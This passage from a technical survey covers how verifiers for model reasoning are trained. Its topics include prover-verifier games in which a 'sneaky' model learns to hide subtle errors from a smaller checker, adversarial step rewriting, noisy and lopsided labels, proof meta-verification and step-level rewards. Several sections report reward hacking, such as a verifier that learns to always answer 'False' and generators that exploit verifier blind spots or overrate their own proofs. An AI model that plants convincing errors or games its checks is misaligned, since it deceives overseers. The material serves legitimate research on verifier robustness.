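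The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. People recognised fewer of them in later rounds, which suggests that errors convincing to a small verifier also tend to convince people in a hurry. But this result comes from a pilot with 10 people, who judged the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue could explain the decline, although practice should have made them better at the later rounds.

GPT-4 also rated short portions of the sneaky solutions. Over the rounds, the average rating rose while the worst portion of each solution stayed poor, so the errors became confined to smaller parts of the solutions. In one late example, two flatmates need paint for 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solution gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, rounds up to four gallons instead of three, and reasons correctly from there. Another late solution got a high score despite stating that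 November has 11 days. Few people would miss that, so the errors a small verifier overlooks aren't always subtle.

### Games over single steps

The more recent *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for "self-play critic", uses a similar game over individual steps. One 7-billion-parameter model rewrites a correct step into a wrong one, and another, the critic, writes a short assessment and decides whether the step is correct. The winner gets a reward of +1 and the loser −1.

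Changing a step doesn't always make it wrong. Chen and colleagues test each change by having a third model finish the solution several times from both versions. They keep the pair only if the original step leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered one never does. Training also penalizes the sneaky model when its change fails this test. Without that penalty, only 12.1% of its changes made the solution fail, about a third of the rate after normal training.

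The benchmarks contain human judgements of steps from ordinary model solutions, so they test whether training on artificial errors carries over to natural ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Before the game | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, all steps | 70.8 | 76.8 | 77.7 |
| PRM800K, correct steps | 67.8 | 59.4 | 74.8 |
| PRM800K, wrong steps | 74.2 | 86.1 | 76.9 |
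| DeltaBench, correct steps | 45.9 | 68.4 | 68.2 |
| DeltaBench, wrong steps | 64.0 | 49.3 | 52.8 |

Overall accuracy improves on all three benchmarks, but a large part of the gain comes from accepting more correct steps. On DeltaBench, which uses long solutions from reasoning models, the final critic catches fewer errors than the original. The original rejected more than half of the correct steps there, so it caught many errors simply because it rejected so many steps. Even so, the game was designed to teach a critic to spot subtle errors, so one might have expected it to raise the last row.

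The second round improved the critic only when the two models were fairly evenly matched. The first-round sneaky model fooled the first-round critic 13.2% of the time, and training on data from that pairing lowered the critic's ProcessBench accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues instead paired the sneaky model with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time, and combined the data from both rounds. This produced the 77.7% in the table. These results fit the argument that a verifier learns little from negatives it already rejects, though Chen and colleagues suggest overfitting as the immediate cause of the drop to 72.0%.

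Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train a model that alters solution steps against a process reward model, both based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. One of their examples shows the errors getting subtler. In a problem about rolling a die twice, the model miscounts the odd faces early in training. Later it correctly finds a 1/3 chance of rolling a 2 if the first roll was odd and 1/6 if it was even, but then takes the plain average, 1/4. The right answer is the weighted average, 2/9, because the first roll has only a 1/3 chance of being odd.

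They used the PRM to guide four larger models on five mathematics benchmarks and report an average gain of 3.4 points over the best earlier PRM. The average gain calculated from their individual scores is only about 2.3 points. For one of the four models, the printed averages differ by 12.6 points, but the gap on any single benchmark is at most 6.4, so at least one average must be wrong. All of the new PRM's gains over the earlier one came on benchmarks other than the one closest to the training data, as we would expect if varied errors help a verifier generalise.

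### Learning the adversary's habits

If an adversary writes most of the wrong solutions and another role writes most of the correct ones, the verifier can learn to recognise style instead of correctness, as it can when humans write the correct solutions. Ordinary sampling largely avoids this risk.

Kirchner and colleagues checked for this by training a very small classifier to tell the two roles apart. It was almost perfect by the end of the first round but little better than chance in the last, so by then the verifier could no longer rely on style. With another reward, which prioritized being wrong over being convincing, the roles stayed easy to tell apart throughout. The verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool under that reward, and the team suspects the difference in style was the reason.

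*TraceForge* (2026) describes a similar failure in a critic trained to tell real reasoning from a model's imitations. A critic smaller than the generator learned shortcuts within a few hundred steps. It scored well on new pairs, but the generator learned nothing from its judgements. The developers solved this by using a critic at least as large as the generator, the opposite of what worked for Kirchner and colleagues. But the tasks differ. The *TraceForge* critic has to identify the author, so stylistic clues are valid evidence under its training labels. In a prover-verifier game, style helps the verifier only while it happens to match correctness.

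The step-level games have the same weakness. Juneja and colleagues' PRM trains on correct steps from the dataset's written solutions and wrong steps from the adversary, while Chen and colleagues' critic trains on correct steps from ordinary models and wrong steps from the sneaky model. If the critic had partly learned to recognise the sneaky model's edits, it would accept more steps from ordinary models, including wrong ones, as it did on DeltaBench. The PRM800K results don't show this pattern, so this explanation is only a possibility.

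Even without a difference in style, a verifier learns only about the errors that its adversary makes. Juneja and colleagues' PRM often missed solutions that used a theorem where it doesn't apply, for example by applying a convergence test for alternating series to a series whose terms don't strictly alternate. The team suspects that the adversary had trouble producing such errors. The program that checks the adversary's errors also accepts only fairly small edits of a correct step, whereas a natural mistake may follow from a wrong plan for the whole solution.

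Zou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Hide and Seek with LLMs*, argue that a model trained to deceive a rater tends to settle on superficial disguises, such as altered constants. The paint solution, with its 3.25 in place of 2.875, fits that description. In their game, the opponent must explain the error well enough for a third model to correct it. They report 16.8% to 31.4% higher diagnostic accuracy than baselines such as GPT-4o. But the opponent sees the correct answer, which gives it a simple way to tell that a solution is wrong. The result is therefore little evidence of how well a verifier would choose among candidates without an answer key.

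### When is an adversary worth the cost?

For best-of-k, ordinary sampling still takes the least compute and gives the most realistic negatives. Selecting hard negatives also yields failures the generator really made, but it changes how common each kind of failure is and requires a larger pool of samples.

Producing hard negatives takes more compute than selecting them because the adversary needs training too. Kirchner and colleagues' game uses reinforcement learning in every round to train a model 100 or 1,000 times the size of the verifier. When the adversary produces single wrong steps, checking them takes further compute. In *SPC*, each change the sneaky model made had to be checked with several completed solutions, and only 21.5% of the changes derailed the solution at first, rising to 33.6% later. The extra compute can be modest, though. Juneja and colleagues' training took 72 GPU-hours,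 compared with 60 for the best earlier method.

None of these experiments compares using an adversary with spending the same amount of compute on sampling and selecting natural failures, so we can't conclude from them that producing hard negatives works better for best-of-k. The case for producing them is stronger when a generator will train against the verifier's score. That training rewards any error the verifier accepts, including kinds that ordinary sampling almost never produces, so an adversary's errors may be more like the ones the verifier will have to catch than natural failures are.

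## What happens when the labels are wrong, lopsided or missing?

Selecting or producing hard negatives requires a way to tell which solutions are wrong. For most of the verifiers described so far, a program does this by comparing final answers or running tests, but it makes mistakes. It can accept flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer or faulty code that passes its tests, and it can reject a right answer written in an unexpected form.

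On the Andy problem, a solution that subtracts only 50 metres and then miscalculates 140 − 50 as 40 would pass despite its two errors. Finding such false positives usually requires human review. The annotators in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) flag a right answer if the solution skips essential steps or shows a misunderstanding of the problem or a theorem, but they may ignore slips that don't affect the result. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a similar review of 680 solutions to 170 problems. A model drafted the error categories, and people then checked every solution. Most of the errors in the flawed olympiad solutions in *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) were logical fallacies and guesses.

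Lucky answers matter most on hard problems. Suppose 1% of flawed solutions happen to reach the right answer. If a generator solves a problem soundly 90% of the time, 1,000 samples contain 900 sound solutions and about one lucky one. If it does so only 1% of the time, 1,000 samples contain 10 sound solutions and about 10 lucky ones, so about half of the solutions labeled correct are flawed.

### Right answers that the checker rejects

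Programs that compare answers rarely accept a wrong one, but they often reject right ones. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 solutions that a widely used rule-based checker had marked wrong, and had two language models review them. Both models judged 38.5% of the solutions correct. The team checked 200 of these by hand and agreed with the models on all but one. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer, followed by formatting and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

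The share of correct answers that a checker recognises depends heavily on the material. *Checking the Checkers* reports that rule-based checkers recognise 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average. On a more varied set of questions, the three checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) recognised only 35% to 58%, although at least 98% of the answers they accepted were right.

Like wrong answer keys, these errors account for a growing share of the apparent failures as the generator improves. If the checker rejects one correct answer in ten, 29% of the solutions it rejects are correct when the generator is right 80% of the time, and 66% when the generator is right 95%.

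These errors also follow a pattern. If the checker tends to reject answers that contain words, a verifier trained on its labels can learn that such answers are wrong. More labels from the same checker would reinforce the mistake.

### Why the mistakes collect among the hard negatives

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 solutions, half of them correct, and the checker wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones. The checker then marks 5,250 solutions as incorrect. Assume also that the verifier is already fairly good and, for simplicity, that it scores every solution either 0.9 or 0.02.

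| Solutions marked incorrect | Total | Scored 0.9 | Scored 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really wrong | 5,000 | 200 | 4,800 |
| Really correct | 250 | 225 | 25 |

Only 4.8% of the negatives are mislabelled, but 53% of the 425 high-scoring negatives are. Under the ordinary classification loss, where a negative's weight equals its score, the mislabelled solutions account for about 42% of the total weight. If the verifier improves until it gives only 50 of the wrong solutions a high score, 82% of the apparent hard negatives are correct solutions that the checker mislabelled.

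The same happens to false positives. A positive has a weight of 1 minus its score, so a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning, and that the verifier rightly scores at 0.1, has a weight of 0.9. Training then pushes the verifier to accept reasoning it had correctly scored low.

A practical remedy is to review only the suspicious cases. In the example, a slower, more accurate judge would need to reread 425 solutions instead of 5,250. RocketQA's filter did this for text retrieval. Xu and colleagues' TinyV does something similar, using a small language model to review answers that the rule-based checker rejects.

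### Tests that are incomplete or wrong

Test suites for code often make the opposite error and accept wrong programs. Hosseini and colleagues trained V-STaR on MBPP, a set of Python tasks. According to *Checking the Checkers*, MBPP's original tests accept 15.3% of a base model's programs that a larger set of tests rejects, though on inspection only about half of these programs are wrong. Some of the programs labelled correct in the training data for V-STaR's programming verifier were therefore probably wrong.

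Tests written by a model can be both incomplete and wrong. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) asked programmers to review model-written tests for 300 Python solutions. The programmers judged 21% of the tests correct and complete, and another 53.6% correct but incomplete. Of the solutions that failed the model's tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts. Agreement between the model's tests and the experts' tests was barely better than chance.

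Gureja and colleagues then examined whether a solution should have to pass every test. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 synthetic solutions selected with different pass thresholds, alongside a fixed set of other data. In most programming languages, requiring a 100% pass rate gave worse results than requiring 60% to 80%. The benefit of a lower threshold depended on good tests. With a threshold of 70%, accuracy on a difficult benchmark rose by about a point if the tests targeted edge cases, but fell by half a point if they were basic.

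Stricter filters also removed a disproportionate share of the hard problems from the training set. Raising the number of tests per problem from one to two improved the model by 3 points, but using three or four made it worse. In a separate experiment, a training set with more hard problems beat one with more easy problems by 6 points. Part of the benefit of a looser threshold may therefore come from keeping hard problems, not from the partly failing solutions themselves. When the team held the problems fixed, training on solutions that passed 85% of their tests on average produced a model 3 points better than training on solutions that passed 5%.

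All of these experiments trained generators. A program that fails one test in five may still be worth imitating, but using it as a positive example for a verifier could be a labelling error. The results suggest a different policy for verifiers, with programs that pass every test as positives, programs that fail nearly every test as negatives, and the rest reviewed or dropped. The drawback is that many hard negatives will be among the rest, because a program with a subtle bug fails few tests.

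### When nearly all the solutions are wrong

Correct labels can still be lopsided. If 95% of a generator's solutions are wrong, a verifier that rejects everything is 95% accurate but useless. A fairer measure averages its accuracy on correct solutions and on wrong ones, which gives this verifier 50%.

In principle, a verifier that gives numerical scores can handle the imbalance. Reducing the share of correct solutions from 50% to 5% divides the odds that any given solution is correct by 19, so an ideal verifier would lower all its scores to match and rank the candidates exactly as before. Training such a verifier is difficult because always giving a low score already achieves a low training error, and the few correct solutions provide little information about what distinguishes them from incorrect ones.

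Verifiers that give a verdict and learn by reinforcement learning are more exposed. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, trained one on data in which about 75% of the solutions were wrong. It soon answered "False" almost regardless of the solution, since that earned the reward three times out of four. Training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions solved the problem. (*RL Tango*'s developers reweighted the two classes after their verifier, too, began to reject everything.)

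A training set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions can still be lopsided within each problem. Suppose a generator solves problem A in 95 of 100 attempts and problem B in 5 of 100. Half of the 200 solutions are correct. A verifier that accepts every solution to A and rejects every solution to B is right 95% of the time, but it can't choose between two solutions to the same problem.

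Pairing a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, as V-STaR does, prevents this. Any part of the score that depends only on the problem is the same for both solutions, so it cancels out in the margin between them. If the verifier gives both solutions the same score, its loss is log 2, or about 0.69, however low that score is.

Balancing the labels by discarding wrong solutions is simpler than reweighting, but it throws away useful data. Of 1,000 solutions with 50 correct, it keeps only 50 of the 950 wrong ones. If 19 of the 950 are convincing failures, on average only one remains. Reweighting keeps all 950 and counts each correct solution 19 times as much as each wrong one. But it gives false positives the same extra weight, and they are most common on problems where correct solutions are rare.

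### Learning why a solution is wrong

The outcome label marks the solution that puts the market 90 metres away as "incorrect", without indicating that the subtraction is right and the mistake is counting the school trip only once. A verifier has to infer this by comparing many solutions, and it may instead learn a feature that merely correlates with the error.

Yang and colleagues address this with Mirror-Critique, which turns each label into an explanation. They train a generator by reinforcement learning and save the solutions it writes during training. They give a small model the problem, one of these solutions and a correct reference solution. The model writes a step-by-step critique that doesn't mention the reference and ends with "True" or "False". They keep the critique only if this verdict matches the outcome label. The verifier first learns to imitate the critiques without seeing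 the reference, then trains by reinforcement learning on its own verdicts.

In one example, the task is to find the smallest number of games 16 teams can play in a tournament so that among any three teams, two have played each other. The generator answers 65. According to the critique, the solution should have subtracted the largest number of games that can be left out, 64, from the 120 possible games to get 56.

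The verifier writes 16 critiques of each new solution, and the share of "True" verdicts becomes the solution's weight in a vote on the final answer. The table gives the accuracy in percent over five mathematics benchmarks. Every method except the first uses 16 solutions per problem.

| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter generator | 7-billion-parameter generator |
|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 49.2 | 57.3 |
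| Majority vote | 55.7 | 61.8 |
| Verifier after imitating critiques | 55.5 | 62.2 |
| Verifier after reinforcement learning | 58.2 | 63.0 |

Training the model to imitate critiques was not enough to clearly beat majority voting. It was still necessary, because the base model hardly ever produced a usable critique before this training, so reinforcement learning would have had little to reward. The system's gains over voting are modest given that it also writes 256 critiques per problem.

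A critique with a matching verdict can still be unsound. When people checked two samples of 30 critiques that had passed the filter, they found 24 accurate in one and 23 in the other, so about a fifth of the training examples may contain faulty reasoning despite having the right verdict.

Using a reference answer can also produce misleading labels. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of labelling the steps of 64,000 solutions. In one, a 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution once with the right final answer in view. In the other, it checked each solution 16 times without the answer, and a majority vote decided the label for each step. They trained verifiers on both sets of labels and tested them on ProcessBench, whose F1 score combines accuracy on correct and on flawed solutions. The majority-vote labels produced a verifier that scored 67.5, compared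 with 66.4 for labels made with the answer and 63.9 for labels from a single check without it.

Rahman and colleagues explain that a model that knows the answer tends to approve flawed steps if the solution ends correctly and to fault sound ones if it doesn't. The difference of 1.1 points is small, but it is notable that repeated checking could replace the answer key. The majority verdict from repeated checks matched the team's hand labels on 89% of 788 steps, while a single check matched them on 76%.

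### Proofs, which have no answer key

When the task is to prove a statement, the question already gives the conclusion, so only the reasoning can be right or wrong. The best-known attempt to train a verifier for proofs is *DeepSeekMath-V2*, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had a DeepSeek model write proofs and revise each over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap.

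The verifier is a language model that reads a problem and a proof, writes a summary of any flaws it finds and gives a score. It trains by reinforcement learning. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is

R = R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|)

where R_format is 1 if the response has the required form and 0 if not. Scoring a worthless proof at 0.5 therefore earns half the reward, and scoring it at 1 earns nothing.

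This reward has the same weakness as Yang and colleagues' filter. A verifier can receive the full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the flaw it identifies isn't there. A generator that used this feedback to revise its proof would be fixing the wrong thing.

Shao and colleagues' solution is a second check that they call meta-verification. Experts graded the verifier's analyses on whether the flaws existed and justified the score, and the team trained a meta-verifier to predict these grades. The verifier's reward then became

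R = R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|) · R_meta

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade for the analysis. An invented flaw now reduces the reward even if the score is right. On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed equally accurate. However, the meta-verifier that measured this improvement also supplied the reward, so part of the rise may reflect analyses that suit its preferences.

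### Training the generator to admit its mistakes

The proof generator trains on the verifier's scores. It writes a proof and then an assessment of that proof in the verifier's format. Apart from a check of the format, its reward is

0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · R_meta

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score, and R_meta is the grade for the generator's self-assessment. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator rates it as worthless and explains why, and 0 if the generator gives it a perfect score. Shao and colleagues added the second term because the generator, when asked to judge its own proof, tended to call it correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

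In each iteration, the team trains the verifier first, then trains the generator starting from the verifier's weights. The next verifier starts from a model that combines the ability to verify solutions with the ability to generate them.

### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the generator improves, it writes proofs whose flaws the verifier may miss in a single attempt. These proofs are the most useful for training the verifier, but they also take experts the longest to score. Shao and colleagues automated the scoring.

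1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of each proof.
2. For every analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier checks several times whether the flaw is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis reports a flaw that survives, the proof gets a 1.
5. The team discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

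The procedure relies on the fact that confirming a flaw someone has pointed out is easier than finding it, and that many attempts can find a flaw that one attempt misses. If a single analysis has a 10% chance of spotting a flaw, 16 independent analyses spot it at least once 81% of the time, and 64 do so 99.9% of the time.

In the last two iterations, this procedure completely replaced the human scoring. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but give no figures.

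### Results in competitions

For the hardest problems, the final model runs a long search. It writes 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, selects the 64 best proofs so far, and revises each using eight analyses, mostly ones that report flaws. It repeats this until a proof passes all 64 checks, up to a maximum of 16 times.

Experts graded the results. The model earned gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where it solved five of the six problems, and at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved four of six and got partial credit for a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks, and it usually found the real gaps in its other proofs itself.

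These scores show that the whole system works, but not how much the hard proofs contributed. Shao and colleagues don't compare their verifier with one trained on the same number of easier proofs, or with one whose training stopped after the human-scored iterations. Better base models, the meta-verifier and the very large search could each account for part of the success.

### What adding hard proofs does to a verifier

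Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer to the missing comparison in *AdvancedMathBench*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, adding one ingredient at a time. To find hard proofs, they had a model judge each proof several times, kept the ones where its verdicts varied, and paid experts to annotate them. The table gives percentages on 94 proofs held out from training.

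| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 |
| Rewarded for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 |
| Rewarded for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 |
| With additional hard proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 |
| With additional valid proofs | 81.4 | 77.0 |
| Accepting only if eight checks agree | 79.4 | 85.0 |

Training on the hard proofs made the verifier better at rejecting invalid proofs but worse at accepting valid ones, and slightly worse overall. The cause was again class imbalance, since most of the hard proofs were invalid. The team restored the balance by having models repair about 1,200 flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, then adding the repaired versions as positive examples. The verifier's acceptance rate for valid proofs rose by almost 25 points, while its rejection rate for invalid ones fell by less than 3.

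With only 94 test proofs, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the change in acceptance is too large for that. The hard proofs also enlarged the training set, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of hardness from the effect of more data. Like Duan and colleagues' selection by uncertainty, this way of choosing proofs misses the flawed ones that the model always accepts.

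Kong and colleagues also measured how often a verifier reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs in their benchmark, but only 55.1% with an adequate explanation of the error. About a quarter of its correct rejections were therefore partly luck. This result and the third row of the table both support Shao and colleagues' decision to reward the analysis as well as the score.

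### Do verifiers share their blind spots?

Labelling proofs by checking them repeatedly works only if the checks are at least partly independent. If the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, 64 analyses will miss it just as one would. The procedure in *DeepSeekMath-V2* then gives the flawed proof a score of 1, so the most convincing flawed proofs enter the training set as positives.

Using different models has limited benefit. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading models used as judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

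In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how far unanimous model verdicts can be trusted. They kept a proof only if all five judgements from three models agreed. They divided the proofs into 30 groups by problem source, prompting method and the model that wrote the proof, and had people check a sample from each. Twelve groups failed because people disagreed with the unanimous verdict too often. In the other 18, people agreed with it 94.3% of the time on average. The checks took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 for scoring every proof by hand.

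A verifier trained on a filtered consensus can evidently surpass each of the models that supplied the labels. Trained on labels with the bad groups removed, the largest *ProofVerifier* model was 82.4% accurate on 238 proofs scored by people, while two of the three models that had supplied the labels reached about 74.5%. Blind spots that the labeling models share still limit this kind of training.

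Different model verifiers can still make the same grading errors, as happened with NVIDIA's entry at the 2026 IMO. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which uses a similar search to *DeepSeekMath-V2* and largely the same reward for proofs, but without the self-assessment term. It scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Its own verifiers had estimated about 32, as had a separate jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Both gave too much credit on the same two problems, where the official graders awarded one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a "shared blind spot" in verification by models.

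Their system accepts a proof only if 16 judgements by two versions of the model all give full marks. On 300 mostly difficult proofs, measured against the outside jury's scores, this rule accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Requiring only 14 of the 16 votes would have accepted 17% of the incorrect proofs. The proofs accepted under the strict rule are therefore good positives, but the rejected ones are very poor negatives because they include most of the correct proofs. This is a good reason to confirm each reported flaw before labelling a proof as wrong, as Shao and colleagues do.

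### Labels from a proof checker

Labels that don't come from a language model would avoid the blind spots that language models share. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman et al., 2026) gets its labels from Lean, a program that mechanically checks proofs written in a formal language. A model writes each step of a proof twice, in ordinary prose and in Lean's language, without feedback from Lean. Steps before the first one Lean rejects are labelled correct, and the rest incorrect. The verifier trains only on the prose versions.

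The method produced 10,634 proofs with 152,000 labelled steps, without human labelling. The model was always trying to prove the theorem, so the errors are its own, as in ordinary sampling. The reward also accounts for lopsided labels. For a proof with both correct and incorrect steps, the main part of the reward is the share of correct steps the verifier accepts multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it rejects, so giving every step the same label makes that part zero.

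But Lean also rejects mathematically sound steps when their formal version is badly written. The team uses a second model to filter these out, with limited success. When another model reviewed a sample from before the final filtering, it disputed 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. The team then removed the error types that mostly reflected bad formal writing. Even in the two largest types that remained, the reviewer judged 13 of 30 rejected steps to be sound. As with programs that compare answers, the "correct" labels are much more reliable than the "incorrect" ones.

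The labels were still useful. A 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on them beat one trained on PRM800K's human labels on four of five benchmarks, including *Hard2Verify*, where it scored 72.8 against 63.1. On ProcessBench, which consists of ordinary solutions instead of proofs, it scored 8 points lower.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also set aside 200 proofs as a benchmark and gave them to four leading commercial models. All four disagreed with the benchmark's labels on the same 26 proofs. The models may share another blind spot, but Lean rejected many sound steps, so some of those 26 labels may be wrong.

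## Does a better verifier make a better generator?

In V-STaR (Hosseini et al.), a better verifier does not make a better generator, because the generator is trained only on solutions that a program has checked, and the verifier is not used in that training.

A verifier can affect results by four routes:

- Selection: the verifier chooses among solutions at test time, as in V-STaR, and the generator doesn't change.
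- Filtering: the verifier decides which solutions the generator trains on.
- Reward: the generator trains by reinforcement learning, and the verifier's score supplies some or all of the reward.
- Feedback: the verifier writes a criticism and the generator revises its solution. The generator can also train while doing this.

A verifier's mistakes do more harm when its score is used as a training reward than when it is used to filter or rank candidates. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, argues that errors tend to average out in filtering and ranking if the candidates were produced without access to the verifier's scores. Training, however, searches for outputs that score well, including those that score well by mistake, so one rare kind of error can be enough to make the score useless. Best-of-k is also a search, as the earlier example with 64 candidates showed, but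 it doesn't train the generator to produce more convincing failures.

### Filtering the training data

Hosseini and colleagues tested filtering on MBPP's Python tasks. In each of three rounds they sampled 64 programs per problem instead of 16, ran the tests, and kept only the eight passing programs that the current verifier scored highest. They added failed programs up to a total of 16 per problem. The final generator had a pass@1 of 46.34%, and best-of-64 accuracy was 53.2%.

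The V-STaR paper reports that filtering solutions with a verifier during the rounds gave no substantial gain over the standard method, which is simpler. It describes the standard 7-billion-parameter V-STaR as on par with the 34-billion-parameter CodeLLaMA, which solves 55% of the MBPP problems, so filtering may even have done slightly worse. But with 500 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so a small effect in either direction wouldn't be detectable.

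This result comes from one task and one way of sampling, and the verifier could add little because every program it ranked had already passed the tests. It could only remove false positives or rank some correct programs above others. Removing false positives may not matter much here. *Checking the Checkers* describes a reinforcement learning experiment in which MBPP's weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged. Ranking correct programs could also do harm. V-STaR's scores are likelihoods, so the top eight programs out of 64 are probably the most conventional ones, and a generator learns more from varied solutions.

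A filter helps more when it catches errors that the labels miss. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) gives the example of a solution that reaches the correct answer, 45, despite including the step 9 × 5 = 50. The paper's filter recomputes every step and rejects this solution. The paper attributes its continued accuracy gains over several rounds to the cleaner data. But this filter is a program with fixed rules, so the result provides little evidence about trained verifiers.

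A generator can also act as its own verifier. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged its own solutions and trained on the ones it accepted. With the best settings, its scores on two versions of a programming benchmark rose by 4.2 and 6.7 points. Stricter filtering helped only if the model wrote enough solutions per problem, since otherwise too few passed.

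Even without labels, a verifier has to beat majority voting to be useful. On a maze task in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), filtering by majority vote worked about as well as filtering with a perfect check of every move, so a better verifier could have added almost nothing.

### Rewarding individual steps

In ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program gives a solution a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. In GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, the generator writes a group of solutions to each problem, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Every token in a solution gets the same credit, so training reinforces a correct solution's clumsy steps along with its good ones.

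*RL Tango* adds a verifier that judges each step. The verifier reads a solution, writes a short analysis of every step, and marks each one correct or incorrect. If the solution has K steps, a correct step earns 1/K and an incorrect one −1/K. Dividing by K means that the generator can't collect more reward just by splitting its work into more steps. A token's step credit is the sum of the rewards for its own step and all later ones, after the algorithm has rescaled them relative to the group. The total credit is

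(1 − α) · (credit for the final answer) + α · (credit for the steps)

With GRPO, α shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001. The verifier therefore guides the generator mostly early in training, when guidance is most useful, and has little influence later, when the generator might have learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

The verifier also trains by reinforcement learning. It gets a reward of 1 if its overall verdict agrees with the answer check, plus a smaller reward for following the required format. Nobody labels the individual solution steps. The hope is that the verifier will learn to judge them anyway, because it has to reason through them to reach the right verdict. The verifier trains alone for 40 training steps, and then the two models take turns, with three generator updates for each verifier update.

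The class reweighting mentioned earlier, which stops the verifier from rejecting everything, weights each solution in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of solutions with the same label, correct or wrong. If 90 solutions are wrong and 10 are correct, each correct one counts three times as much as each wrong one. Together, the wrong solutions then have three times the influence of the correct ones, instead of nine times.

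The generator in the main experiment was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics. The verifier was a general Qwen model of the same size that was initially worse at mathematics, so a verifier doesn't have to be the stronger model to be useful. The table shows the percentage of problems the generator solved in one attempt after 200 training steps.

| Benchmark | Plain GRPO | With the verifier |
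|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 74.6 | 81.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 36.9 | 43.9 |
| Average | 37.0 | 46.1 |

The average gives small benchmarks as much weight as large ones, and the doubling on AIME 2025 means six correct answers instead of three. The gains of about 7 points on MATH and OlympiadBench are more reliable. Two other reinforcement learning algorithms gave almost the same averages, which rose from 37.2 to 46.7 with one and from 37.1 to 46.9 with the other.

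### Is it the verifier, or the extra computation?

The comparison gives both generators 200 training steps, but the second system also writes a check of every solution and trains a verifier. As a rough estimate, count writing a solution or a check as one unit of computation and training on it as another. Plain GRPO then uses 2 units per solution, or 400 over 200 steps. A generator step with a verifier uses 3, because the verifier also writes a check. A verifier step uses about 2.2, because it needs one new solution for every five checks. With 200 generator steps and about 107 verifier steps, the second system uses about 835 units, roughly twice as much as plain GRPO.

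However, the generator with the verifier needed only 60 steps to match plain GRPO's 200-step result on MATH. By the same count, that is about 312 units, compared with 400 for plain GRPO. The checks are probably longer than the solutions, which could cancel out this difference, but extra computation doesn't look like the main explanation. *RL Tango* doesn't include the most direct test, which would be to run plain GRPO until it had used the same amount of computation.

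The denser reward probably explains a good part of the gain over plain GRPO, because a simpler verifier with dense rewards seems to achieve much of it. Cui and colleagues' method, described earlier, also rewards a generator within each solution, but its verifier gives scores without writing any analysis. In *RL Tango*'s reproduction, which used the same starting model and data, this method averaged 44.8 on these benchmarks. *RL Tango*'s own system reached 49.5 after 300 generator steps, though the lengths of training may not match.

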